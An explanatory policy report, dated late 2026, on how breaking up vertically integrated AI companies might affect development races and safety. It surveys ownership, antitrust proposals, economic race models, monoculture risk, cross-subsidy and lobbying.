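# Effects of Breaking Up Integrated AI Companies on Racing and Safety

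## What integrated AI companies are and what a breakup would change

An integrated AI company trains some of the most capable AI models and also owns another part of the business, such as the chips that run the models, the data centres that house the chips, or the consumer products through which people use the models. Google is the fullest example. Breaking up such a company means putting some of those parts under different owners. Most people who call for this do so for economic reasons, because they want more competition and less power in the hands of a few large firms. But a breakup would also change the conditions under which companies build and test powerful AI, and people who worry about AI safety disagree on whether that change would be for the better.

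### The layers of the industry

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a guide from a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the AI supply chain into infrastructure, models and applications. It helps to split infrastructure in two, which gives four layers: chips, cloud, models and products.

Chips are the specialised processors that do the calculations. Nvidia is the best-known seller, while Google designs its own chips to train its models. Cloud companies fill data centres with chips and rent out the capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world cloud market in early 2024. The industry uses "compute" to mean chips, data centres and the electricity that powers them. Corrigan describes access to compute as typically the most expensive part of developing AI.

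In the model layer, developers use compute to train a general-purpose model on very large amounts of data, then adjust it with smaller amounts of more carefully chosen data. A frontier developer is a company that does this at or near the highest current level of capability. Products are what people use, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, or an AI feature inside an email program. The company that offers a product may not have trained the model behind it. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) gives the example of a startup whose medical diagnostics tool sends requests to another company's model and presents the results. Businesses paid more than $37 billion for this kind of access in 2025.

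Owning several layers makes a company more self-sufficient and gives it leverage over rivals, who may have to buy from it. Google has its own chips, cloud, models and phone software, so its costs are relatively low and other companies have little leverage over it. In mid-2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells its own coding tool, cut off Windsurf, a popular coding tool, from Claude after reports that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI might buy it. A cloud company with its own models could similarly cut off rival model developers from compute.

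### Who owns what in December 2026

| Company | Layers it owns | Main outside suppliers of compute | Main outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Chips, cloud, models (Gemini), products (Search, Android, YouTube) | Nvidia (chips for cloud customers); a reported deal with SpaceX | Publicly traded |
| Microsoft | Chips, cloud (Azure), models, products (office software, GitHub) | Nvidia (chips) | Publicly traded |
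| Amazon | Chips, cloud (Amazon Web Services), models (Nova), products (online store) | Nvidia (chips) | Publicly traded |
| Meta | Data centres for its own use, models, products (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp) | Nvidia (chips) | Publicly traded |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Data centres, some of them leased to others; models (Grok); products (Cursor, a coding tool) | Nvidia (chips) | Publicly traded; Nvidia holds a stake |
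| OpenAI | Models, products (ChatGPT, Codex) | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |
| Anthropic | Models, products (Claude, Claude Code) | Google, Amazon, SpaceX | Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%); also Microsoft and Nvidia |

The first five are integrated companies. The newest of them is SpaceX, the rocket maker, which bought xAI and then Cursor. Its income from AI reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Part of that comes from leasing compute to customers that reportedly include Anthropic and Google.

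OpenAI and Anthropic are independent developers in the sense that no company in another layer owns them. But the distinction between independent and integrated companies is blurry, because ChatGPT is as much a mass-market product as anything Google sells, and both developers depend heavily on integrated rivals for compute and money.

Anthropic's dependence is the better documented of the two, because the company went public in November 2026 and had to disclose its contracts. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes the prospectus. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. Yet Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About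 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through a cloud company's marketplace. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies may put their own need for compute first. It has been looking for other suppliers, and The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* names SpaceX among them.

OpenAI has come to depend on several large companies. It had already raised about $4 billion from various investors when Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest $10 billion in cash and cloud credits. In return, according to Corrigan, Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider, received a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products and took a large share of future profits. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank,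 along with a partnership with Amazon (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Nvidia also promised OpenAI a financial backstop, which it cut from $250 billion to under $120 billion in August (Dina, *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, 2026).

Amazon owns shares of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and sells its own Nova models in competition with theirs. Its stake in OpenAI is roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) interprets such stakes as hedges, because an investor whose own models fall behind still profits from the company that overtook them.

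### Two kinds of breakup

Vertical separation places different layers under different owners. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, has proposed such a split. When an interviewer asked on 1 December 2026 whether Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, she said it would, as Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. One company would then rent out data centres, and another, with a different owner, would train the Nova models and pay for its compute like any other customer.

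Horizontal breakup splits one company into several that compete in the same layer. If a court divided Google's model business in two, gave each half a copy of Gemini and a share of the researchers, and told them to compete, there would be two frontier developers instead of one. Vertical separation does not automatically add a developer, and whether it would depends on which companies could afford to carry on alone.

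A third measure is also often called a breakup. An authority can order a company to sell its shares in another company, as it might order Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. The two firms are already separate, so the order would only end Google's part-ownership. Their contracts would remain, and Anthropic would still owe Google $121.3 billion for compute. Whether the sale made Anthropic independent of Google in practice would also depend on what happened to that contract.

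### What campaigners and authorities have asked for

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has drawn up the most convenient menu. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists four separations within the AI industry:

- keep cloud companies out of the market for AI models;
- make large technology firms sell their cloud businesses;
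- keep companies that make AI models out of other AI-related markets;
- stop chip designers from investing in AI developers.

The institute adds some measures on energy, among them a bar on large technology companies owning energy companies and data centres.

These options would affect different companies. The first two apply to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, though the second would let Google keep both Gemini and Search and separate only its cloud business. The third could also apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a strict version would separate OpenAI from ChatGPT. The fourth targets Nvidia, which holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. So "break up the AI companies" can mean taking away a developer's compute, its products or its investors, and there is no reason to expect each to have the same effect on safety. All four are vertical separations, so none would divide a single model business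 into competing companies.

Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is the newest plan in Washington. She published it as a framework on 1 October 2026 and had not introduced it as a bill by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) sets out the terms. Every AI company would need a federal charter, reapproved every ten years. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Chartered companies could not operate in search or social media, or hold stakes in one another. High-risk systems would need testing in isolated government facilities and then federal approval before release. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

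The plan therefore combines a breakup with a safety floor, a legally binding minimum of safety work for every frontier developer. Jayapal's office presents the two as parts of one remedy. Its press release, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026), describes the billionaires and technology giants in control of AI as "locked in a dangerous race to the bottom". The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which firms would have to sell what.

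Some critics of the large companies want rules of conduct instead of a breakup. Ramzanali and Wheeler would let model providers keep their products but forbid them from discriminating unfairly against customers who compete with them, much as earlier laws did with railways and telephone companies.

US authorities sought one item on this list and then backed away. In November 2024, in its case over Google's monopoly in online search, the Justice Department asked for an order that would have made Google give up its interests in rival AI companies. Brennan (2025), in *Felled by the Deregulatory Headwinds*, explains the department's reasoning that large companies gain control over promising AI developers through investments and partnerships, and that Google's search profits paid for Google's. An AI company in which Google had invested objected in a February 2025 court filing, summarised by the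 law firm Mintz (2025). It said a forced sale would depress its market value and make it harder to stay competitive "in the tight race at the AI frontier", to the benefit of larger rivals.

On 7 March 2025 the US Department of Justice (2025) dropped the request and asked only that Google give notice of future AI investments. The department cited evidence it had gathered while preparing its proposals, and the news site Verdict describes the aim as avoiding unintended consequences in the AI sector. Brennan, of AI Now, instead saw the government as going along with the new administration's wish to speed up AI. By the time of Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, Google had invested about $33 billion in the company.

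US agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Two federal judges found that Google holds illegal monopolies, one in search and one in advertising technology, but neither broke the company up (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*). Part of the difficulty was practical. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University told Hendrix that Google had called its systems next to impossible to disentangle, and that the government had not brought the engineering expertise to show otherwise. The search case is still under appeal, and Amazon and Apple still face trials.

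Companies are still combining layers. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that Nvidia has agreed to pay almost $13 billion for Hugging Face, the main public library of open AI models, and that American and European regulators are asking whether the deal would tie the library's users to Nvidia's chips. A breakup in the near future would probably need a new law. So far breakups have only been proposed, so there is no policy to observe yet.

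### Racing and safety coordination

Racing means developing or releasing models faster, with less safety work, because rivals might do so first. Ordinary competition is broader and includes cutting prices or hiring better engineers, which are not racing in this sense. A developer is racing if, for example, it planned eight weeks of testing but stops after three because it hears that a rival will release in four.

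Safety coordination is when rival developers make agreements or share information to reduce risk. It ranges from a warning about a newly found flaw to a joint decision to slow down. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, so that they can slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", business slang for keeping new competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from the other political direction, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they accept that safety talks should take place and propose a way to structure them. The suspicion is understandable because an agreement among leading companies to hold back their products can protect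 those companies as well as the public.

Some people expect a breakup to produce more frontier developers, each with less time for testing, and to make agreements on the pace of development harder to reach. Others see the large integrated companies as the hazard, because their money, compute and mass-market products let them release models quickly and resist control. They expect a breakup to weaken that power. Still others think the outcome depends mainly on whether binding safety rules apply to every developer, and much less on how many developers there are or who owns them.

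## The case that more independent developers means a more dangerous race

People who fear that breakups would make AI more dangerous point out that safety work takes time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Opponents of breakups argue that each additional competitor increases the pressure to rush, for two reasons. Waiting becomes riskier because one more company might release first. And if hasty development causes a disaster that harms everyone, the company that rushed bears only a share of the damage, which shrinks as the number of companies grows.

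More developers can make the race more dangerous even if every company is careful, because a developer that would gladly test for longer may expect its rivals not to wait. People can hold this view without liking the large companies, as long as they believe that three big developers are safer than six smaller ones. The worry applies to any breakup that adds developers, such as a horizontal one.

### A race between teams

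The argument usually starts from a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

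The maximum level of skill, µ, also matters. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. So does enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where a team does not care who builds the AI as long as it works, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If a team cuts safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by an amount that does not depend on the number of rivals. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n among n evenly matched teams. So each added team leaves the benefit of cutting safety unchanged but reduces the expected harm from the cut. When no team can gain by changing its own safety level, the probability of disaster is 1 −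 µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. With µ and e both at 1, the probability is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five.

The result is similar when all teams know one another's skill. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, and the runner-up is usually closer when there are more teams. With the same values, the risk is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five.

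Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows its own skill but not that of its rivals. Only unskilled teams take risks in this version, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, five teams are still more dangerous than two, with a risk of 72 percent against 56. At a µ of 5, five teams are safer, with a risk of 1.3 percent against 3.0. At this level of enmity, two and five teams are equally dangerous when the risk is about 5 percent, so additional teams help only where the race was already fairly safe.

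Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to change the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. They write that splitting a team could help only in very specific situations, and that someone would have to make sure the two halves did not remember each other's capabilities. That is a serious problem for a horizontal breakup. If Google's model business were split in two, both halves would start with the same model and with researchers who had worked together for years, so each would know the other's capabilities better than most rivals do.

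The model is very simple. There is one winner, only the winner's safety counts, and the percentages depend on the values chosen for µ and e. The model shows how more rivals could lead to less care, but not how large the effect would be in the AI industry.

### What one more rival does to the value of waiting

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much more dangerous the race becomes with more independent developers. Gan models the period between the arrival of an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. The larger the share, the sooner it reaches the second milestone.

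The model represents danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. Hazards add up over time, so 1 percent a month for a year gives a total of 12 percent, which is about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. Going slowly lowers the total by letting safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, but it also means the world spends more months exposed at each level, which raises the total. Gan calls the net reduction from one more month of delay the value of a month. A value of 5 percent means the total hazard falls by 5 percentage points.

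A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future business of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a large commercial prize, and arriving early improves a developer's odds. A developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

With three developers, finishing a month sooner raises a developer's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, of which 0.25 comes from having the money earlier and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. The developer will give that up only if waiting lowers its risk by at least as much. But its delay makes only its own models safer, and they account for a third of the industry's hazard. The value of a month's delay therefore has to be three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percent, before the developer prefers to wait.

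For any number of developers N, the hurdle is

Nr + k(N − 1)p

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), k is the contest sensitivity, or how strongly a head start improves the odds (0.075 per month), and p is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. If one rule set the same pace for all developers, the hurdle would be r alone, because nobody could gain on anyone else and the industry would count all of the danger. Without such a rule, the hurdle differs from r because each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for others (the hazard externality) and because developers compete for the prize.

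As the number of developers N grows, each developer takes into account a smaller part of the total danger and has more rivals from which to take the prize. The prize's share p falls from 0.6 with two developers to 0.5 with three and 0.43 with four, but not fast enough to offset the extra rival.

| Developers | Nr (% a month) | k(N − 1)p (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
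|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under one common rule | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These inputs and results are illustrative and are not forecasts. Gan takes three inputs, the 75 percent risk for three developers, the 18 months and the number of companies, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets k so that three developers choose to spend half their compute on capability, and uses the model to calculate how the risk changes with the number of developers. In a milder case that Gan also reports, three racing developers face a 25 percent risk. The hurdle is then 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule would lower the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan cites surveys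 of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

The table also shows that a third developer adds 22 points of risk, while a fourth adds only 6. A fifth adds none, because developers are already spending 95 percent of their compute on capability, the most they can with 5 percent reserved for safety. So the argument against breakups depends on how many companies have a real chance of winning now. If only two or three do, one more could make a large difference, but if all seven of the large American companies that train their own models do, an eighth would hardly change the pace.

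The reward for arriving early matters at least as much as the number of developers. If that reward were halved, three developers would face a risk of 49 percent, slightly less than two developers face in the table. With no reward, the risk for three would be 12 percent. A breakup that added a developer could therefore leave the race no more dangerous than before if it also made an early lead harder to turn into lasting dominance.

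The table assumes a given amount of hazard divided among the developers, so at the same speed four are together no more dangerous than three. This isolates the effect of competition, but it is an odd description of the world, because every additional company training such a model is another place where something can go wrong. Gan therefore also tries a version in which each developer brings a fixed amount of hazard. The hurdle then peaks at three developers instead of rising with each new one. It is about 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so each developer races hardest when there are three. Total risk still rises with each added developer in all the cases Gan calculates, from one to five. Beyond three, the extra danger comes from having more sources of hazard, even though each developer may be somewhat more careful.

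Gan's model simplifies the race by assuming that developers earn nothing from customers during it, ignore harm to the public, and cannot choose how much to spend on safety. The last assumption matters because, in the model, legally requiring more safety work lowers the risk even while the race continues.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Gan gives each new developer its own full set of compute, but a breakup would more likely divide the existing compute. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race with divided resources in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm in their model divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster but delays arrival. When more firms share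 the same total, a larger part of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

They also find a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to benefit from reaching AGI. With more firms than that, the risk is so high that a firm expects a net loss from reaching AGI, yet the firms keep racing. In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school, Dziuda explained that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions to go faster, and why they ask for common rules, which would let them slow down without losing ground.

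Giving every firm more compute or money always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because a firm that expects to gain from AGI can do more safety work alongside its research. When there are many, extra resources make disaster more likely. Cutting developers off from cheap compute, as some forms of vertical separation might, could therefore raise the risk of disaster in a small field and lower it in a large one. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

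Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would welcome one kind of newcomer, a public project that put safety ahead of speed. Such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to take more care, although it would add a competitor. So even in a model that favours consolidation, the effect of a new developer depends on its aims.

### How people behave when a rival cuts corners

All of this assumes that people respond to a race as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this assumption with 471 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. The safe choice moved a player forward one step, while the unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately.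 After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points.

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The probability of a setback rose with the share of the winner's own choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, but the data did not support them. People who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent chose the unsafe option about as often as people who faced 60 percent, and participants' general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants imitated their opponents. A participant's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 2.3 times as high if the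 opponent had chosen it in the previous round.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, each step ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of an unsafe choice.

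The experiment supports one step in the argument, that haste by one competitor tends to spread to another. It did not show whether the number of competitors matters, because every race had two. It also did not include the hazard externality, so a player's unsafe choices could never set back the opponent. If people imitate the least careful rival they can see, adding competitors would make them more likely to see a careless one, but this is a guess.

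### When another rival brings more caution

Polborn, one of the three economists behind the fixed-pool model, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In this model, each developer chooses how much to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. A single developer is the most careful. Two developers are the worst case, and each additional competitor after that makes the field less reckless.

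In Polborn's model, adding developers can make catastrophe less likely. A developer who goes further than all the others creates all the extra risk and would die in the catastrophe too. The expected harm to that developer from going further stays nearly the same as the field grows, because "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". The benefit shrinks, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins a crowded contest. If the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe and small advantages count for a lot, Polborn's formula gives a catastrophe probability of 42 percent with two developers, 39 percent with three and 32 percent with five.

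The result holds if no developer values winning more than it fears catastrophe, and if the developers settle on the safest outcome that none would abandon on its own. They could instead all drop their restrictions, since holding back alone would then protect no one. More importantly, the result assumes that all the technologies share the same threshold, so a fifth developer that goes no further than the other four adds no danger. If each company can make its own mistakes, as in Gan's version with a fixed hazard per developer, the fifth does add danger, and the benefit of greater caution has to outweigh it. Separate mistakes seem more realistic for AI, because each developer trains, tests and secures its own models.

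Rivals may also delay releasing products to learn from each other. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a product now or test it privately for one period first. A release shows everyone whether the product is safe, while a private test may miss a flaw. The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market when the other joins.

A numerical example shows how the race begins. Suppose two firms are developing competing products, and 20 percent of such products are unsafe. A safe product earns 1 unit per period for a firm with the market to itself, while an unsafe one costs the firm 4.5 units in liability. An early release then loses 0.1 units on average (0.8 − 0.9). If private tests catch every flaw, the two firms together do best by waiting to test. But suppose the first to release would later keep 65 percent of the market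 instead of 50. If the products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, the extra 15 percent is worth 0.12 units on average (0.8 × 0.15). This exceeds the loss, so both firms release without testing.

If the risks are unrelated, both products are safe only 64 percent of the time. The advantage of being first falls to 0.096 units, and neither firm wants to start a race. Each would still release early if it expected the other to, because sharing the market halves the expected loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. Similar products make a race more likely, which is worrying because AI companies train their models by much the same methods.

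The incentives change when private tests are poor and the products are alike. A rival's release is then the best safety test available, so each firm would rather let the other go first. Competition can then lead to fewer early releases than the two firms would choose together. For a given first-mover advantage, rivals race when an unsafe product is fairly unlikely and hesitate when it is more likely. When the danger is high enough, firms stay out of the market whether or not they compete. In another two-firm model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), evenly matched firms also pause while their capabilities are only slightly ahead of safety research.

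So the claim that competition always hastens releases is too strong. But the chance to learn from a rival's release gives a firm a reason to wait only if the damage from a bad release is limited. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and prevent further harm. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but in a catastrophe like the one Gan and Polborn model, the firm that waited would be destroyed along with the firm that released first.

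## The case that integrated giants are a safety hazard

In race models such as Gan's, the number and speed of developers vary, but none owns a search engine or a cloud business. People who see large integrated companies as the main danger think these models leave out most of the problem. They argue that a giant can spread one faulty model through many products, pay for a faster race with profits from other businesses, use its size to resist regulators, and hold back a more careful rival that depends on it. Some of these critics write about monopoly and others mainly about safety. They think a breakup could make AI safer even if it left more developers in the race.

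### One flaw in many products

An integrated company can train one family of models and build it into everything it sells. If Google's testers miss a flaw in Gemini, such as a way to trick it into revealing private data, every product that relies on Gemini has the flaw too, and an attacker needs to find it only once. The flaw also reaches other businesses that use Gemini. Meta paid for access to Gemini and used it to detect harmful content on Facebook and Instagram, according to MarketScale, so an error in Google's model could have weakened a competitor's safety checks.

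Corrigan warns that the American AI industry could become a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses and blind spots. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. To show the danger of relying on too few suppliers, Corrigan cites the July 2024 failure at the security company CrowdStrike, which disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. Developers in a monoculture can also miss better methods. American developers had spent years building ever-larger models when DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to American chips, surprised them with a more efficient approach.

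But CrowdStrike is a separate company that sells security software. Its customers failed together because they had bought the same product, not because they had the same owner. A breakup would make this kind of failure less likely only if the separated businesses chose different models, and an independent Google Search might well keep buying Gemini. Corrigan lists OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the giants, among the companies that have followed the same approach. Developers that use similar data and training methods can end up with similar flaws whoever owns them, and so could two halves of a divided Google.

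Real variety would make it less likely that every model fails at once, but more likely that at least one has a serious flaw. Suppose each model has a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If everyone uses one model, there is a 10 percent chance that everything fails together. With five models whose flaws are unrelated, the chance that all fail is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one has a serious flaw rises to 41 percent. Five models are better for a hospital that can switch to another supplier, but one is safer for everyone if a single flawed model is enough to cause a catastrophe. The monoculture argument is therefore much stronger for outages and cyberattacks than for the disasters that Gan and Polborn model.

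Variety also matters among the people who look for flaws. Konwinski argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) that "safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation improved because many people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Fewer people can do that for AI when the best models, the largest computers and many of the leading researchers are inside a few closed companies.

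Konwinski's essay calls for a research commons rather than a breakup. The commons would be an institution with public and charitable funding where scientists could work on frontier models without joining a private company. Konwinski accepts that it could not match the budgets of the largest developers, but expects it to find safety methods that they overlook. The commons would also give more people access to systems that might help someone make a biological weapon, a danger that Konwinski takes seriously. The proposal shows that a person can accept much of the case against concentration and still prefer a remedy that leaves Google intact.

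### Profits that pay for the race

A developer with no other business has to keep persuading investors that its models will eventually make money. A giant can cover years of losses with money from advertising or online shopping. Its rivals must then raise more money to keep up, so the giant's spending can set the pace for everyone. Von Thun and Hanley (2024), in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, call this use of other revenue cross-subsidy. They note that Meta had absorbed more than $40 billion in losses on virtual reality, and call on governments to break up existing concentrations of power in the AI industry.

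Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year.

Meta is the clearest example of cross-subsidy because it builds data centres for its own use and has no large cloud business to help pay for them. Its plan to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 therefore depends on its advertising income and on investors who trust that income. Corrigan thinks Meta probably could not have afforded even the roughly $27 billion it spent on data centres in 2024 without the wealth built up from social media.

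Google's parent company, Alphabet, now spends more cash than its businesses bring in. In the third quarter, its capital spending was $51.4 billion, or 121 percent of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026) reports that the shares fell by nearly 13 percent in a day in response to the results, which also included disappointing advertising revenue. So even Google has begun to need outside money and has to worry about what investors think of its spending.

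Not all of this spending speeds up Gemini. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and some of the new data centres serve customers such as Anthropic, so capital spending is a poor measure of how fast Google's own researchers are racing.

Independent developers have also raised enormous sums, but much of OpenAI's money comes from Amazon and Nvidia, so profits from shopping, cloud computing and chips help fund independent developers too. If a court separated Gemini from Google but let Google keep investing in Anthropic, much of the subsidy would remain. Banning such investments would remove more of it, although Anthropic's sale of shares to the public suggests that other investors could replace part of the money.

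The critics are right that other businesses have paid for much of the race, but it is less clear that cutting off the money would make the race safer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, taking resources away from a small group of developers can increase the risk because they have less to spend on safety. Critics also suspect that product divisions press for early releases, while defenders reply that advertising income lets a lab be patient.

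### Political influence and sanctions

A company with large profits can hire lobbyists to weaken a safety bill and, if the bill passes anyway, fight the regulator in court for years. Once hospitals and government offices rely on its products, suspending them would hurt the public as well as the company. A company that expects regulators to hold back has less reason to fear a penalty when it decides how long to test a model. Corrigan (2025), in *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them*, warns that a concentrated industry could become harder to govern for this reason.

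Integrated companies spend more on lobbying than independent developers. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent about $14.3 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3.2 million, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. Issue One also counted 111 lobbyists working for Alphabet. The totals cover all of the companies' lobbying, including on issues such as taxes, so the share that concerns AI safety is unclear.

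The gap may narrow. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

Independent developers and their investors are much more prominent in election spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total gifts from AI developers, executives and investors at more than $180 million before the November 2026 elections. Much of this money went to two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic,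 though Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's donations to an associated nonprofit could not be used for elections.

The integrated companies also fund super PACs. Meta funds some in Texas and California and joined Google in backing another, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). But the two main networks would keep most of their donors even if Meta and Google were broken up.

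The money has not bought as much as the donors hoped. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive November race, $4.8 million on a Senate seat in South Carolina, also failed.

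The New York race offers some support for having several independent companies, since money connected with rival developers funded opposite sides. A single dominant company would have had no reason to fund both. But smaller companies can pool their money when they want the same thing, as AI companies did when they asked for an exemption from antitrust law, so the companies created by a breakup might still lobby together.

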